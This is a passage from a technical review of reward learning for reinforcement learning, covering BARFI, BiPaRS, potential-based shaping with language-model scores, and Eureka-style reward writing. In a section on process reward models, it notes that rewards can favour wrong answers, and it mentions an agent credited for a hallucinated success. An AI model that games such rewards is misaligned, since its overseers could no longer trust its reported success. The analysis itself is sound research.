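where γ_φ is the learned discount factor and λ is the size of the penalty on it. The penalty keeps the upper level from settling for a reward that simply ignores the hint. Lowering the discount factor makes the agent short-sighted. In the five-by-five grid, the goal is worth about 48 at the start with a factor of 0.9, but less than 1 with a factor of 0.5. A short-sighted agent can therefore still reach the goal only if r_φ gives it good guidance along the way. By rewarding a low discount factor, the upper level favours rewards that indicate quickly whether an action was a good one.

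The learned factor starts at 0.99, and it fell during training in all three tasks where BARFI learned it. Gupta and colleagues set the penalty weight λ to 4 on the grid and on CartPole, where the best primary returns are 100 and 500, so the penalty mainly affects the choice between rewards that lead to nearly equal primary returns.

A learned reward can also make up for flaws in the learning algorithm. The usual policy-gradient estimate leaves out a factor of γ^t that the exact gradient contains, which can bias the result. Gupta and colleagues prove that some choice of r_φ and γ_φ makes the biased update equal the exact one, and they prove a similar result for learning from data that another policy collected. Both proofs set the discount factor to 0 and build the reward from the current policy's long-run value for each action. The agent is already trying to estimate those values, and they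 change with every update. The proofs show that a correcting reward exists, but not that the upper level will find it.

### The implicit gradient, line by line

BARFI's estimate of the hypergradient doesn't need a record of how training went. It uses only a property of the end point. Let Δ(θ, φ) be the average update that the lower level would make to the policy parameters θ under the reward r_φ. If training has converged to θ*, then

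```
1.   Δ( θ*(φ), φ )  =  0
2.   ∂Δ/∂φ  +  ∂Δ/∂θ · dθ*/dφ  =  0
3.   dθ*/dφ  =  −H⁻¹ A            with  H = ∂Δ/∂θ  and  A = ∂Δ/∂φ
4.   dJ_p/dφ  =  −v H⁻¹ A         with  v = dJ_p/dθ  at θ*
```

In line 1, the policy has converged, so its average update is zero. If the reward changes slightly and training converges again, the average update is still zero, so its total change is zero. Line 2 splits that change into the direct effect of the new reward and the effect of the policy's response, which must cancel. Line 3 solves for the policy's response. Line 4 multiplies this response by the ordinary policy gradient on the primary reward to give the hypergradient.

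The two-action problem shows each piece as a single number. Let θ be the logarithm of the odds of the right action. The derivative of the shaped reward plus 0.5 times the entropy is

```
Δ(θ, w)  =  p(1 − p) · [ (1 − 2w) − 0.5·θ ]
```

which is zero at θ* = 2 − 4w. At w = 1 this gives θ* = −2 and p = 0.12, so p(1 − p) is 0.105. Then H is −0.5 × 0.105, or −0.0525, A is −2 × 0.105, or −0.21, and v is 0.105. Line 3 gives a response of −4, and line 4 gives 0.105 × (−4) = −0.42, the same hypergradient as before.

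H is hard to invert when the policy has many parameters. For a policy with 10,000 parameters, H has 100 million entries, and inverting it takes on the order of 10,000³ operations. H may also have no inverse, if small changes to some parameters don't affect the shaped return. Gupta and colleagues deal with this by penalising large policy parameters or by rewarding entropy, as the temperature does in the example. These terms also smooth out the jumps in the upper-level objective.

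To avoid the inversion, BARFI uses a Neumann series, the matrix version of the sum 1 + x + x² + … = 1/(1 − x):

```
−H⁻¹  =  η · [ I + (I + ηH) + (I + ηH)² + (I + ηH)³ + … ]
```

This holds if −H has only positive eigenvalues and η is small enough. The software starts with the vector v, repeatedly multiplies it by (I + ηH), and adds up the results. Each multiplication needs only the product of H with a vector, which automatic differentiation can compute without building H. Time and memory then grow in proportion to the number of parameters.

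In practice the sum has to stop early. Gupta and colleagues used six terms, with η at 0.0005 or 0.001. In the two-action problem, six terms with η = 10 give a hypergradient within about 1% of the correct value, but with η = 1 they give only −0.12. The sign is right in both cases. With many parameters, stopping early can distort the hypergradient's direction as well as its size, because the sum falls short by more for some combinations of parameters than for others.

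Suppose the policy has converged, φ changes slightly, and the lower level makes six plain gradient updates with step size η. Differentiating through those updates gives the same six-term formula as the shortened series. BARFI as run therefore estimates the effect of a few small updates from the end point of training. This weakens Gupta and colleagues' objection to the short look-ahead of earlier methods, because BARFI's look-ahead is also short, although it starts from a policy that should be near convergence.

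BARFI also only approximates the converged policy. It begins with a warm-up of 30 to 150 episodes on the plain sum of the rewards. Each later round collects three new episodes, updates the reward and the discount, and makes 15 policy updates on stored episodes, starting from the previous policy. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that 15 updates may not reach convergence, but they argue that a small change in the reward only slightly changes the policy that training converges to, so each round starts close to its target.

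### How well did BARFI do?

The main comparison is between BARFI and two alternatives, the plain sum of the rewards and a form of potential-based shaping. For CartPole, the helpful auxiliary reward gave 5 for matching a good controller's action and −1 for any other action, and the misleading one reversed those signs. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, and the primary reward is 1 for reaching the top. One auxiliary reward was given for pushing in the direction of travel, which is a known solution, and the other was given for speed.

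| Task and auxiliary reward | BARFI | Plain sum | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, helpful | 487.2 ± 9.4 | 498.9 ± 1.0 | 8.98 ± 0.2 |
| CartPole, misleading | 475.5 ± 15.5 | 9.04 ± 0.2 | 500 ± 0.0 |
| MountainCar, helpful | 0.99 ± 0.0 | 0.99 ± 0.0 | 0.00 ± 0.0 |
| MountainCar, speed | 0.90 ± 0.1 | 0.63 ± 0.1 | 0.00 ± 0.0 |

With a good hint, simple addition scored slightly higher than BARFI on CartPole and matched it on MountainCar. With a misleading hint on CartPole, simple addition's score fell to 9, while BARFI scored only about 12 points lower than it had with the good hint. A designer who can't tell in advance whether a language model's hint is good or misleading would probably accept a loss of that size for the protection. Potential-based shaping got a perfect score with the misleading hint and failed with the good one, because its usual guarantee doesn't cover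 hints that depend on the agent's action, as these do.

The table has no column for an agent trained on the primary reward alone, so the CartPole result shows that BARFI is much better than trusting a bad auxiliary reward, but not that it is better than ignoring that reward. Hu and colleagues did include this comparison, and their results were mixed.

On the grid with 100 points at the goal and 50 at the centre, the learned weight at the centre became negative, which turned the bonus into a penalty, and the agent stopped circling. Gupta and colleagues report this experiment as learning curves averaged over 40 runs, without final scores. They also tried a hint that encouraged the agent to stay near the start in one part of the grid and to approach the goal in another. BARFI learned weights that cancelled the bad part, which a single weight could not have done without losing the good part.

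Gupta and colleagues' largest test was HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose primary reward is for forward movement. The auxiliary reward was a penalty on strong joint forces. With the standard penalty, every method learned to run. When they quadrupled the penalty, only the two versions of BARFI made progress, averaged over 15 runs. This was a modest test of scale because the policy network had one hidden layer of 32 units, the discount factor stayed fixed, and the upper level learned only two numbers, one of them the weight on the penalty.

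BARFI also still needs tuning, so it partly replaces the manual search for a weight with a search for settings under which it can learn one. Gupta and colleagues list 14 settings for BARFI on the grid, compared with 4 for REINFORCE. The 14 include three learning rates, the number of Neumann terms and the length of the warm-up. They searched over ranges for most of these settings, and the experiments took 15 to 16 CPU years in total. They report that performance was usually not very sensitive to the settings.

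### Unrolled and black-box alternatives

Gupta and colleagues built a second version, BARFI unrolled, which stores every lower-level update and differentiates back through all of them. It doesn't assume that training has converged, and it also learned on HalfCheetah. But its memory and computation grow with the number of updates, and Gupta and colleagues don't recommend it. The meta-gradient versions of BiPaRS fall between the two versions of BARFI. One uses a single update, and another keeps a compressed history.

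All these methods need information about how a reward changes the policy. A black-box method gets it by trying different rewards and keeping what works. In the two-action problem, the upper level could train one agent at a weight of 0.8 and another at 1.2. Their expected primary returns are 0.23 and 0.06, which gives a slope of about −0.44, close to the true −0.42. But each episode returns only 1 or 0, so it takes about 30 episodes with each agent before the difference can be clearly distinguished from chance. With thousands of weights to adjust, the noise becomes a serious problem.

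*Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele, 2024) treats the reward function as an agent. This agent is a recurrent network that keeps a memory of the learner's experience so far, and its action at each step is the reward it gives the learner. PPO trains the network across many learners to increase the task return they collect over their whole training, treating their policy updates as part of an unpredictable environment. Each learner starts from scratch and trains for 4,000 steps, and each update of the reward network uses the experience of 30 learners.

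This method needs no second derivatives, and its memory use doesn't depend on how the learner works. It would also work with a learner that uses the reward in a way that software can't differentiate. Pappalardo and colleagues say the main drawback is probably higher variance, but they leave a direct comparison with meta-gradients to future work.

The experiments used three simulated robot-arm tasks: reaching a point, closing a door and pressing a button. Learners trained on the learned reward succeeded much more often than those trained on the benchmark's hand-designed dense reward, and those given only the sparse success signal made almost no progress. The advantage held for new positions of the goal or object. On a harder benchmark with ten types of training task and five new types, success was considerably lower on the new types.

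Although the learned network received only sparse rewards as input, these results depended on the benchmark's dense rewards, which the upper-level objective used during training. The designer still had to write a good dense reward for every training task. The approach therefore suits a designer who has many related tasks with good measurements and wants to learn quickly on the next one. BiPaRS and BARFI work on one task at a time and need only that task's primary reward.

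| Method | What the hypergradient estimate covers | Computation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiPaRS, explicit mapping | The network's reaction to the weights as an input | Lowest | May not match the effect of retraining |
| BiPaRS, meta-gradient | The latest policy update | Proportional to policy plus weight parameters, per sample | Looks one update ahead |
| BiPaRS, incremental | All updates so far | Cube of policy parameters per sample, unless approximated | Too expensive for large policies |
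| BARFI | The end point of training | Proportional to the number of parameters | Assumes near-convergence; cuts the series short |
| BARFI unrolled | Every stored update | Grows with the number of updates | Memory |
| Black-box | Observed returns only | First derivatives only, but many training runs | Noise; needs a family of tasks |

### Would this work with a language model's rewards?

People wrote the auxiliary rewards in the BiPaRS and BARFI experiments, and Pappalardo and colleagues used none. None of the methods that Bahrpeyma's 2026 review lists under bi-level optimisation takes its auxiliary reward from a language model either. The closest language-model methods in the review, Eureka and Text2Reward, use task results to select or rewrite whole reward programs rather than learn a weight for each state. Bahrpeyma also describes a 2025 method by Wang and colleagues in which a teacher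 adjusts the weights on auxiliary rewards as the agent becomes more capable. The method improved on hand-designed rewards in simulated navigation and in off-road driving with a real vehicle.

The formulas do not depend on where the auxiliary reward comes from, which is some reason to expect the results to carry over to language-model rewards. One correction may fix much of a consistent error, such as Llama 2's preference for longer messages, as with the harmful CartPole reward. If the errors are scattered, the weight function has to recognise from the state which judgements are wrong, and it can learn this only from the primary return. In CartPole the dividing line was which way the pole leaned, but the mistakes in ONI's NetHack labels may not follow such a simple pattern.

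Motif and ONI give many events a reward of exactly 0, which BiPaRS can't change because it multiplies the auxiliary reward by a weight. The meta-gradient is also multiplied by the auxiliary reward, so these steps provide no signal for changing the weight. BiPaRS can therefore shrink or reverse a reward that the language model wrongly gives, but it can't add a reward for a useful event that the model wrongly gives 0 to. BARFI's extra term f could supply the missing reward, but it would have to learn it from the primary return without help from the language model.

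It is also unclear whether this approach scales, since the BiPaRS tests ran for up to 4.8 million steps, while ONI's NetHack runs lasted two billion. An upper level also can't compare weights if every agent scores 0, as agents without a hint did on NetHack's harder sparse tasks. A sensible first experiment would use the task of maximising the game score, where feedback is frequent, and replace Motif's fixed weight of 0.1 with a single learned one. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that this simple version could be hard to beat. A fair test would also include the best fixed weight and an agent with no language-model reward.

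## Can a potential function replace the upper level?

An upper level detects a bad hint only when the primary return drops. Potential-based shaping is meant to make that check unnecessary by restricting the auxiliary reward to a form that cannot change which policies are best, however wrong the hint is.

### Why the auxiliary reward cancels out

The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which gives every state a number, usually higher for states that look closer to the goal. The auxiliary reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

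```
F(s, s′)  =  γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)
```

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding this reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged. Adding up the auxiliary rewards over an episode shows why:

```
   [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)]  +  γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)]  +  γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]  +  …
=  γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)
```

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once at the same discount, so they cancel. If the last state has a potential of 0, the total is −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent did. Every policy's return from a given start therefore changes by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

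In the five-by-five grid, suppose the centre has a potential of 50 and every other cell 0, with a discount factor of 0.9. Entering the centre gives a reward of 0.9·50, or 45. Leaving one step later loses 50, which discounts to 45. Circling therefore earns nothing, while going to the goal still earns about 48. If the agent could wait in the centre, it would lose 5 at every step, and over an endless wait the discounted losses would total 50, the same as leaving immediately.

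*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows the converse, that any auxiliary reward not of this form can make a worse policy the best one unless the designer knows more about the environment.

### A language model's score as the potential

The proof doesn't require Φ to be accurate, so a language model can supply it. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) describe a system in which a language model splits a task into subgoals and a reinforcement learner carries them out. When prompted, the model scores how close the agent is to completing the current subgoal, from 0 to 1, and the potential is this score times a constant. They argue that the scores can be arbitrarily wrong in any state without changing the best policies, a protection that the reward programs of Eureka and Text2Reward lack.

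They checked the claim on a problem with three states in a row, using four sets of potentials. Moving forward was still the best policy with one set whose values were 10 to 20 times the size of the primary reward. They have not yet tested language-model potentials in training. In their pilot run, on a small grid world with a key and a locked door, they switched the shaping off because scoring would have taken about two model calls per step. The agent with language-model subgoals succeeded in 9.3% of episodes and plain PPO in 28.1%. Each had three short runs, and the confidence intervals overlapped. The agent with subgoals never got past its first one. The model wrote instructions such as "Turn left to face east again", and the completion check accepted only phrases such as "pick up X".

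Müller and Kudenko (2026) trained agents this way in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. A vision-language model compares two camera images and picks the one closer to the written goal. As in Motif, a small network learns a score from these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. Müller and Kudenko map the score to between 0 and 0.9 and use it as a potential, which keeps it below the reward of 1 for success. They used open vision-language models with 8 and 16 billion parameters, small enough for one graphics card.

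On seven simulated robot-arm tasks, with five runs per task, the method learned faster than training on the sparse primary reward, although only slightly in two tasks. On pressing a button, it also beat a dense reward written by people. The most useful comparison is with RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that uses the learned score directly as a reward. Adding that score to the primary reward helped about as much as the potential did on two tasks, opening a window and opening a microwave. On three others, it kept the agent from learning good policies.

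The labels were often poor. Accuracy ranged from 48% to 75%, and always picking the same position would have scored 49.5%. On the four MetaWorld tasks, the model chose the second image at least 80% of the time, regardless of the images' order. On the two tasks where its accuracy was no better than chance, results with the potential still did not fall below the sparse baseline.

Müller and Kudenko also replaced the model with a simulated judge whose accuracy they could set. When every label was wrong, agents learned more slowly at first but still learned the task and eventually outperformed the sparse baseline. This supports the theorem but also suggests that some of the benefit comes from more varied exploration rather than the model's knowledge.

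### When the guarantee holds

The potential has to be bounded so that the leftover term γ^T·Φ(s_T) goes to zero in an endless episode. A score between 0 and 1 meets this condition.

In episodes that end, terminal states need a potential of 0, a condition Müller and Kudenko take from Grześ (2017). Suppose the grid has a trapdoor next to the start that ends the episode with no primary reward, and the language model wrongly rates it as a shortcut, with a potential of 60. Stepping in earns a reward of 54, and no later step cancels it, so the trapdoor yields a higher return than the goal. The numerical check by Hounwanou and colleagues appears to break this rule. With a potential of 1 in every state, they report a best return of 0.71, but a terminal potential of 0 would give −0.1. The best policy stayed the same in their example, but that isn't guaranteed in others.

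Potentials that change during training need more care. Suppose the centre's potential is 50 when the agent enters and the designer lowers it to 20 before the agent leaves. If the software uses the new value for the exit, the agent gains 45 on entering and loses only 18 on leaving. The two amounts cancel if the software subtracts, on leaving a state, the same value it added on entering. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that changing potentials are safe under a rule of this kind. Müller and Kudenko's software recomputes all its stored rewards whenever the potential changes, so each round of training uses a single potential. *Length Value Model* (2026), which applies potentials to text generation, recommends keeping the potential fixed, because the standard guarantee doesn't directly cover a potential that changes along with the policy.

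The algorithm of Hounwanou and colleagues has a flaw of this type because it scores both the old and the new state against the old subgoal. Suppose picking up the key completes a subgoal with a score of 1, and the agent's score on the next subgoal, opening the door, is 0.2. The next step subtracts only 0.2, so the agent keeps a bonus of 0.8 before discounting. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that even a bonus given once can change which trajectory is best. Scoring the new state against the new subgoal would restore the cancellation.

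### What Gupta and colleagues object to

Gupta and colleagues argue that this safety limits the potential's usefulness. With a terminal potential of 0, the return from step t onwards changes from G_t to G_t − Φ(s_t). The policy gradient multiplies this return by ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t), and subtracting a number that depends only on the state doesn't change the expected value of the product. Plain REINFORCE therefore has the same expected update with or without the potential. If the agent never reaches the goal, the potential adds noise to the updates but does not, on average, move the policy towards the goal.

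It can also add a lot of noise. For example, a policy might face a single choice between the right action, with a reward of 1, and the wrong action, with a reward of 0, and pick each half the time. The table shows the estimated gradient with respect to the log-odds of the right action in this case.

| Potential of the state | After the right action | After the wrong action | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
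| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 5 | −2 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 5.0625 |

A potential equal to the expected return removes the noise entirely. A potential of 5 makes the variance 81 times as large, and each time the agent samples the right action, the update then makes that action less likely. A language model could slow learning in this way if its scores are far above the agent's actual returns.

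Their remaining objection is that Φ cannot depend on the action, while much useful advice is about actions. In their CartPole test, they used hand-written advice about actions as if it were a potential:

```
γ·auxiliary(s′, a′) − auxiliary(s, a)
```

Here the sum leaves −auxiliary(s, a), which differs between actions, so good actions are penalised and bad ones rewarded. This would explain the reversed CartPole scores, where the helpful hint failed and the misleading one succeeded.

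### How a potential can still speed up learning

A potential can help the many algorithms that use learned value estimates as well as returns. A Q-value estimates the return from taking a given action in a given state and acting well afterwards. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003), Wiewiora proved that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose initial Q-values are higher by Φ(s).

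In the grid, this amounts to starting the centre's Q-values at 50. The first time the agent steps into the centre, it raises its estimate for that step towards 45, so it favours that step next time. If it finds nothing valuable beyond the centre, the estimate falls again. A wrong potential therefore slows learning but doesn't change what the agent should eventually learn.

A similar result holds for PPO, which evaluates actions using a critic, a learned estimate of each state's value. A proof in *PROMPTMINER* (2025) shows that a potential doesn't change PPO's estimates of how good each action was if the critic's initial estimates are lowered by Φ. An ordinary critic starts near 0, so stepping into the centre looks 45 better than expected, and the policy shifts towards it. The effect fades as the critic learns the centre's true shaped value. The speed-up thus comes from the critic's initial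 error. The result of Gupta and colleagues doesn't rule out this speed-up, because plain REINFORCE has no critic.

Even a perfect potential can be of little use if the Q-values are initialised badly. Müller and Kudenko examined this case on a 25-by-25 grid in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). If the potential equals each state's true value, the best actions have a shaped value of 0 and all others are below 0. When all Q-values start at 0, trying a best action leaves its estimate tied with those of untried actions, but when they start slightly below 0, trying it raises its estimate above the rest.

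### Rewards for steps of reasoning

Developers face the same problem when they train language models on questions with checkable answers. They often supplement the reward for a correct answer with a process reward model, which scores each line of the language model's written reasoning. *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) examined about 84,000 scored answers in the VersaPRM dataset, where each line gets 1 or −1 and a correct answer earns 1. A wrong answer after twelve good lines therefore gets 12, which is more than the 6 for a correct answer after five good lines.

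Such cases were common in the dataset, where 44.8% of answers were correct but scored below the best-scoring answer to the same question, and 3.2% were wrong but scored highest. Forbes and colleagues propose two corrections. GRM subtracts an answer's average process reward from the reward for each line, so the process rewards add up to 0. ADOPS allows rewards that depend on actions, and adjusts them only as far as needed to keep correct answers scoring highest. Each correction removed all of these ranking errors. The study measured incentives in existing data and trained no model, so it does not show whether the corrected rewards still speed up learning. With GRM, they can do so only if the training algorithm credits individual lines, because the process rewards cancel out in the total for the whole answer.

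A reward can be called potential-based and still change which responses are best. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a score for reasoning quality as the potential and sets the potential of the question itself to 0. The training algorithm gives one reward to each complete response, and the potential differences add up to the score of the finished response. Because this terminal potential is not zero, we cannot conclude from the telescoping sum alone that the best responses stay the same.

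### Putting the advice into value estimates

If a potential amounts to a starting value for Q, a designer could set the Q-values directly and include advice about actions. Wu (2024), in *Enhancing Q-Learning with Large Language Model Heuristics*, had GPT-4 write code that returns a few examples, each with a state, an action and a Q-value. The Q-network trains on these examples and then learns from experience as usual. On eight simulated control tasks, with one to four examples per task, the method reached 80% of peak performance in fewer steps than TD3, the algorithm it builds on. Another standard algorithm, SAC, was faster than the method on the humanoid robot.

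Wu calls this learning unbiased because the effect of the starting point disappears with repeated Q-learning updates. This holds only if the advice eventually stops. Wu's general formula includes the advice alongside the reward in the learning target, so permanent advice would act as an ordinary auxiliary reward and could change the best policy. Even when the advice stops, the theorem guarantees convergence only to the best policy for the transitions the agent has collected. If a bad Q-value keeps the agent away from the only route to the goal, the data won't contain that route, and the learner can converge without finding it. The proof also doesn't account for neural network errors.

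Wu tested recovery from wrong advice on one task, swinging up a pendulum. Advice to let the pendulum hang still, given at several points in training, caused only temporary losses in performance, while an agent with a comparable non-potential reward did not recover. The experiment did not include a potential-based reward, which is the more relevant comparison.

The follow-up method, Q-shaping, also trains the policy directly towards the recommended actions. In *From Reward Shaping to Q-Shaping*, Wu (2024) used GPT-4o on 20 tasks and reports an average gain of 16.87% over the best baseline for each task. On four robot-arm tasks, Wu reports peak performance 253.80% above the better of Eureka and Text2Reward. The setup of these comparisons favours Q-shaping. Wu started 20 agents, dropped the weaker ten after early exploration and averaged the rest, but doesn't describe doing the same for the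 baselines. Eureka also got only one round, although it is designed to improve its rewards over several. Even without this selection of agents, Q-shaping reached the performance threshold on all four robot-arm tasks within a million steps, while TD3 alone did so on one.

### What each approach buys

A potential function keeps the best policies optimal from the first step, even if the hint is wrong and no primary return has revealed the error. This is most valuable when every early agent scores 0, because an upper level then has no differences in return to learn from. However, the hint can only be about states, and its influence fades as the value estimates improve. Putting advice into Q-values allows hints about actions too, but the guarantee then depends more on what the agent explores.

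An upper level can use hints about actions and keep useful ones permanently. But it must learn from primary returns which hints to rely on, and a bad hint can do serious damage in the meantime. Neither Gupta and colleagues nor Müller and Kudenko gave the same language-model hints to both an upper level and a potential function, so the evidence doesn't show which learns faster.

The two can also work together, with the upper level adjusting the potential function. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier work of this kind, and *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) draws on potential-based shaping to learn a term that is added to a reward model trained on preferences. If the combined system meets the conditions above, a poor upper-level update can slow learning but cannot change which policies are best.

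Those policies are optimal only under the reward that the potential supplements. A potential would not have stopped Motif's agent from hallucinating the oracle, because the success check counted a hallucinated oracle as success. A potential also cannot define a task on its own, because without a primary reward every policy's total reward is −Φ(s₀), and circling is as good as reaching the goal.

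## How is a reward learned when there is no task reward?

A potential function can only supplement a task reward. When there is no task reward, the designer needs a complete reward function and a way to judge it, and language models can help with both. Researchers have taken two main approaches. In the first, the language model writes a reward program once, and a numerical search adjusts the numbers in it until the program ranks behaviour as the language model does. In the second, the language model rewrites the program after each training run. Unlike the BiPaRS and BARFI experiments, the work on both approaches used real language-model output. Much of it also used a measure of success that the language model did not supply.

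### Self-alignment: fitting the numbers to a ranking

Zeng, Mu and Shao (2024), in *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment*, took the first route. They gave GPT-4 a list of the variables and functions available in the robot's software. GPT-4 described the skill, broke it into steps with a list of dos and don'ts for each, and wrote a reward function in Python. The prompt required every number in the function to be an adjustable argument, so the program came with a set of free parameters θ, such as the weight on gripping an object. The method then repeats four steps:

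1. The lower level trains the policy on the current reward for a fixed period, such as 10,000 steps.
2. The software records five trajectories from the new policy. If the learner stores past experience, it adds five older trajectories, spread evenly over the range of rewards.
3. The reward function ranks the trajectories. GPT-4 ranks them too, from a text that lists the value of each reward feature at the final step.
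4. The upper level collects every pair on which the two rankings disagree, adds an equal number on which they agree, and searches for parameters that fit GPT-4's choices better.

The search in step 4 is a Bayesian update. With R_θ as a trajectory's total reward, the probability of a parameter setting given GPT-4's choices is

```
P(θ | choices)  ∝  P(θ) · Π  exp( β·R_θ(preferred) ) / [ exp( β·R_θ(preferred) ) + exp( β·R_θ(other) ) ]
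```

where the product runs over all the pairs. Each factor is the Bradley–Terry formula, with a constant β that expresses how reliably GPT-4 picks the better trajectory. Zeng, Mu and Shao set β to 0.9, which allows for some wrong rankings, and treat all values of θ in the permitted range as equally likely beforehand. A sampling algorithm called Metropolis–Hastings then tries random changes to θ and favours those that raise this probability. The software adopts new parameters only if they reduce the number of disagreements. Several settings often do so equally well, because a ranking doesn't pin down a single reward, and the software then takes the one closest to the current values.

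The update can correct errors like the one in the cabinet tasks, where the first reward gave a lot for touching the handle and little for pulling it, so the robot learned to hold the handle and stay there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward is contact + w · pull, with w at 0.5. One trajectory holds the handle without pulling and scores 10 for contact. Another pulls the drawer open but loses its grip, and scores 6 for contact and 5 for pull. The reward ranks the first trajectory higher, by 10 to 8.5, but GPT-4 prefers the second. The formula gives GPT-4's choice a probability of 0.21 at the current weight, 0.50 at w = 0.8 and 0.86 at w = 1.2, so the search raises w. The pairs that the reward and GPT-4 already ranked the same way help keep w from rising so far that it reverses other judgements.

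GPT-4's ranking of trajectories can also agree with the reward's ranking while the policy fails. If every trajectory misses the object, both may put the nearest miss first, which leaves no disagreement to correct. When the rankings agree but the success rate is below a threshold (50% with the learning algorithm SAC, 10% with PPO), GPT-4 receives a description of the run and suggests new values for the reward terms that seem too weak or too strong. The software uses only the direction of each suggested change, because GPT-4 is unreliable with exact numbers. It searches for a new value in that direction and rejects any change that creates a new disagreement. On a peg-insertion task, GPT-4 recommended less weight on approaching a peg the robot already held and more on moving it to the hole.

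This step and the stopping rule both need a success rate, and a success check is itself a sparse primary reward. Self-alignment never trains the policy on this reward, but uses it to decide when the language model's judgement isn't enough.

### What self-alignment achieved

Zeng, Mu and Shao tested the method on nine simulated tasks. Six came from the ManiSkill2 benchmark: picking up a cube, picking up household objects, inserting a peg, opening a cabinet door, opening a drawer and pushing a chair. The other three came from Isaac Gym: opening a cabinet with a robot arm, pushing open a door with two simulated hands, and opening scissors with the same kind of hands. They compared the method with expert-written rewards, GPT-4's original reward left unchanged, and the earlier systems Text2Reward and Eureka.

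On five of the ManiSkill2 tasks, the updated reward did about as well as the expert's reward. On the chair task, it reached 84% success, while the expert's reward peaked at 35%. GPT-4's unchanged reward almost never led to success with the cube or the peg. Self-alignment also improved the rewards that Text2Reward generated for four of these tasks.

Both parts of the method raised success on the chair task, from 69% with the unchanged reward to 74% with ranking updates alone, 76% with directional adjustments alone and 84% with both. On the cabinet door, where the unchanged reward already reached 97%, ranking updates alone added nothing and directional adjustments added two percentage points. In the full method, a low success rate triggers the directional adjustments, so part of the gain depends on information that GPT-4's rankings don't contain.

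The comparison with Eureka also counted tokens, the pieces of text for which users of a language model pay.

| Isaac Gym task | Best success, self-alignment | Best success, Eureka | Tokens, self-alignment | Tokens, Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet | 100% | 100% | 15,633 | 64,698 |
| Door | 100% | 0% | 17,543 | 1,284,924 |
| Scissors | 94.54% | 0.24% | 130,969 | 1,338,778 |

The door and scissors results are weak evidence against Eureka. Each of its rewards was scored after only five epochs of training, and Zeng, Mu and Shao observed that visible progress often took hundreds or thousands. Eureka was therefore choosing between rewards that all scored about zero. It also kept calling GPT-4 until it reached the limit of 50 rounds, which accounts for much of its token use.

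In self-alignment, GPT-4 reads only the final step of each trajectory, so it can't judge tasks where the path matters, such as walking in an S shape.

### Eureka: rewriting the program

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) takes the second approach. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward. It writes 16 reward programs, and the system trains a policy on each. A fitness function F scores the policies, and GPT-4 is then given the program whose policy scored highest and asked for 16 improved versions. Each search has five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches for each environment.

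GPT-4 also receives a text summary of how each reward component, and F itself, changed during training. The summary can show, for example, that a penalty stayed near zero throughout and so had no effect. When the researchers cut this summary to the values of F alone, the average score on the nine Isaac tasks fell by 28.6%.

People had written F as part of the benchmark. It was a plain success check for the 20 two-handed tasks and took various forms for the nine Isaac tasks. Eureka's rewards matched or beat expert-written rewards on all nine Isaac tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks, or 83% overall. The average normalised improvement was 52%. F was used both to select each program and to compute the reported scores, so these results show that the search is good at raising F, but not that F measures what the designers wanted.

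Ma and colleagues write that F may not match what people want and that many open-ended tasks have no F. As an alternative, they had a person watch a simulated humanoid run and describe in words what to change. They asked 20 people to compare the resulting policy with one trained on Eureka's best original reward. A large majority preferred the policy trained with human comments, which ran a bit more slowly but had a safer, more stable gait.

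Text2Reward, introduced by Xie and colleagues a month before Eureka, gives people a larger role. A language model writes a dense reward program from a compact description of the environment, and can revise it after a person comments on the trained policy. Text2Reward has no automatic score for choosing the best program. Later studies often use only its first program as a baseline, without the revisions based on human feedback.

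### Video as the judge

A vision-language model can supply the comments instead. In *Language-Model-Assisted Bi-Level Programming for Reward Learning from Internet Videos*, Mahesheka, Xie and colleagues (2024) gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a short online video of an animal or athlete and a recording of a simulated robot. Gemini described how the robot's motion fell short of the motion in the video, and GPT-4o used the comments to write new reward code. After five rounds, the system returned the last reward rather than using a score to choose among the candidates.

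The researchers describe this as a chain rule in words, in which Gemini indicates how the behaviour should change and GPT-4o indicates how the reward should change to produce that behaviour. These steps are only analogous to the two factors of the hypergradient, because nothing guarantees that a written suggestion will lead to an improvement. The researchers call GPT-4o the lower level, although it changes the reward, which is part of the upper level's role.

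They tested five motions, including a spider's jump and a dog's hop, with five runs each. For evaluation, an expert tuned a separate score for each motion by trial and error, and ten people rated how closely the robots' motions matched the videos. The method beat Eureka on all five motions and did about as well as a version in which a person wrote the comments. It also beat a version of Eureka that used the expert's evaluation score as its F, though that version generated only four programs per round.

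The comparison with ordinary Eureka depends on the fitness functions the researchers wrote for it, and some of these were poor. The one for spider jumping added forward speed to the absolute value of vertical speed, so falling counted as much as rising. For the split landing, the formula in the paper's appendix increases as the legs move away from the split position. If the software used it in that form, Eureka was optimising for the opposite of the intended pose.

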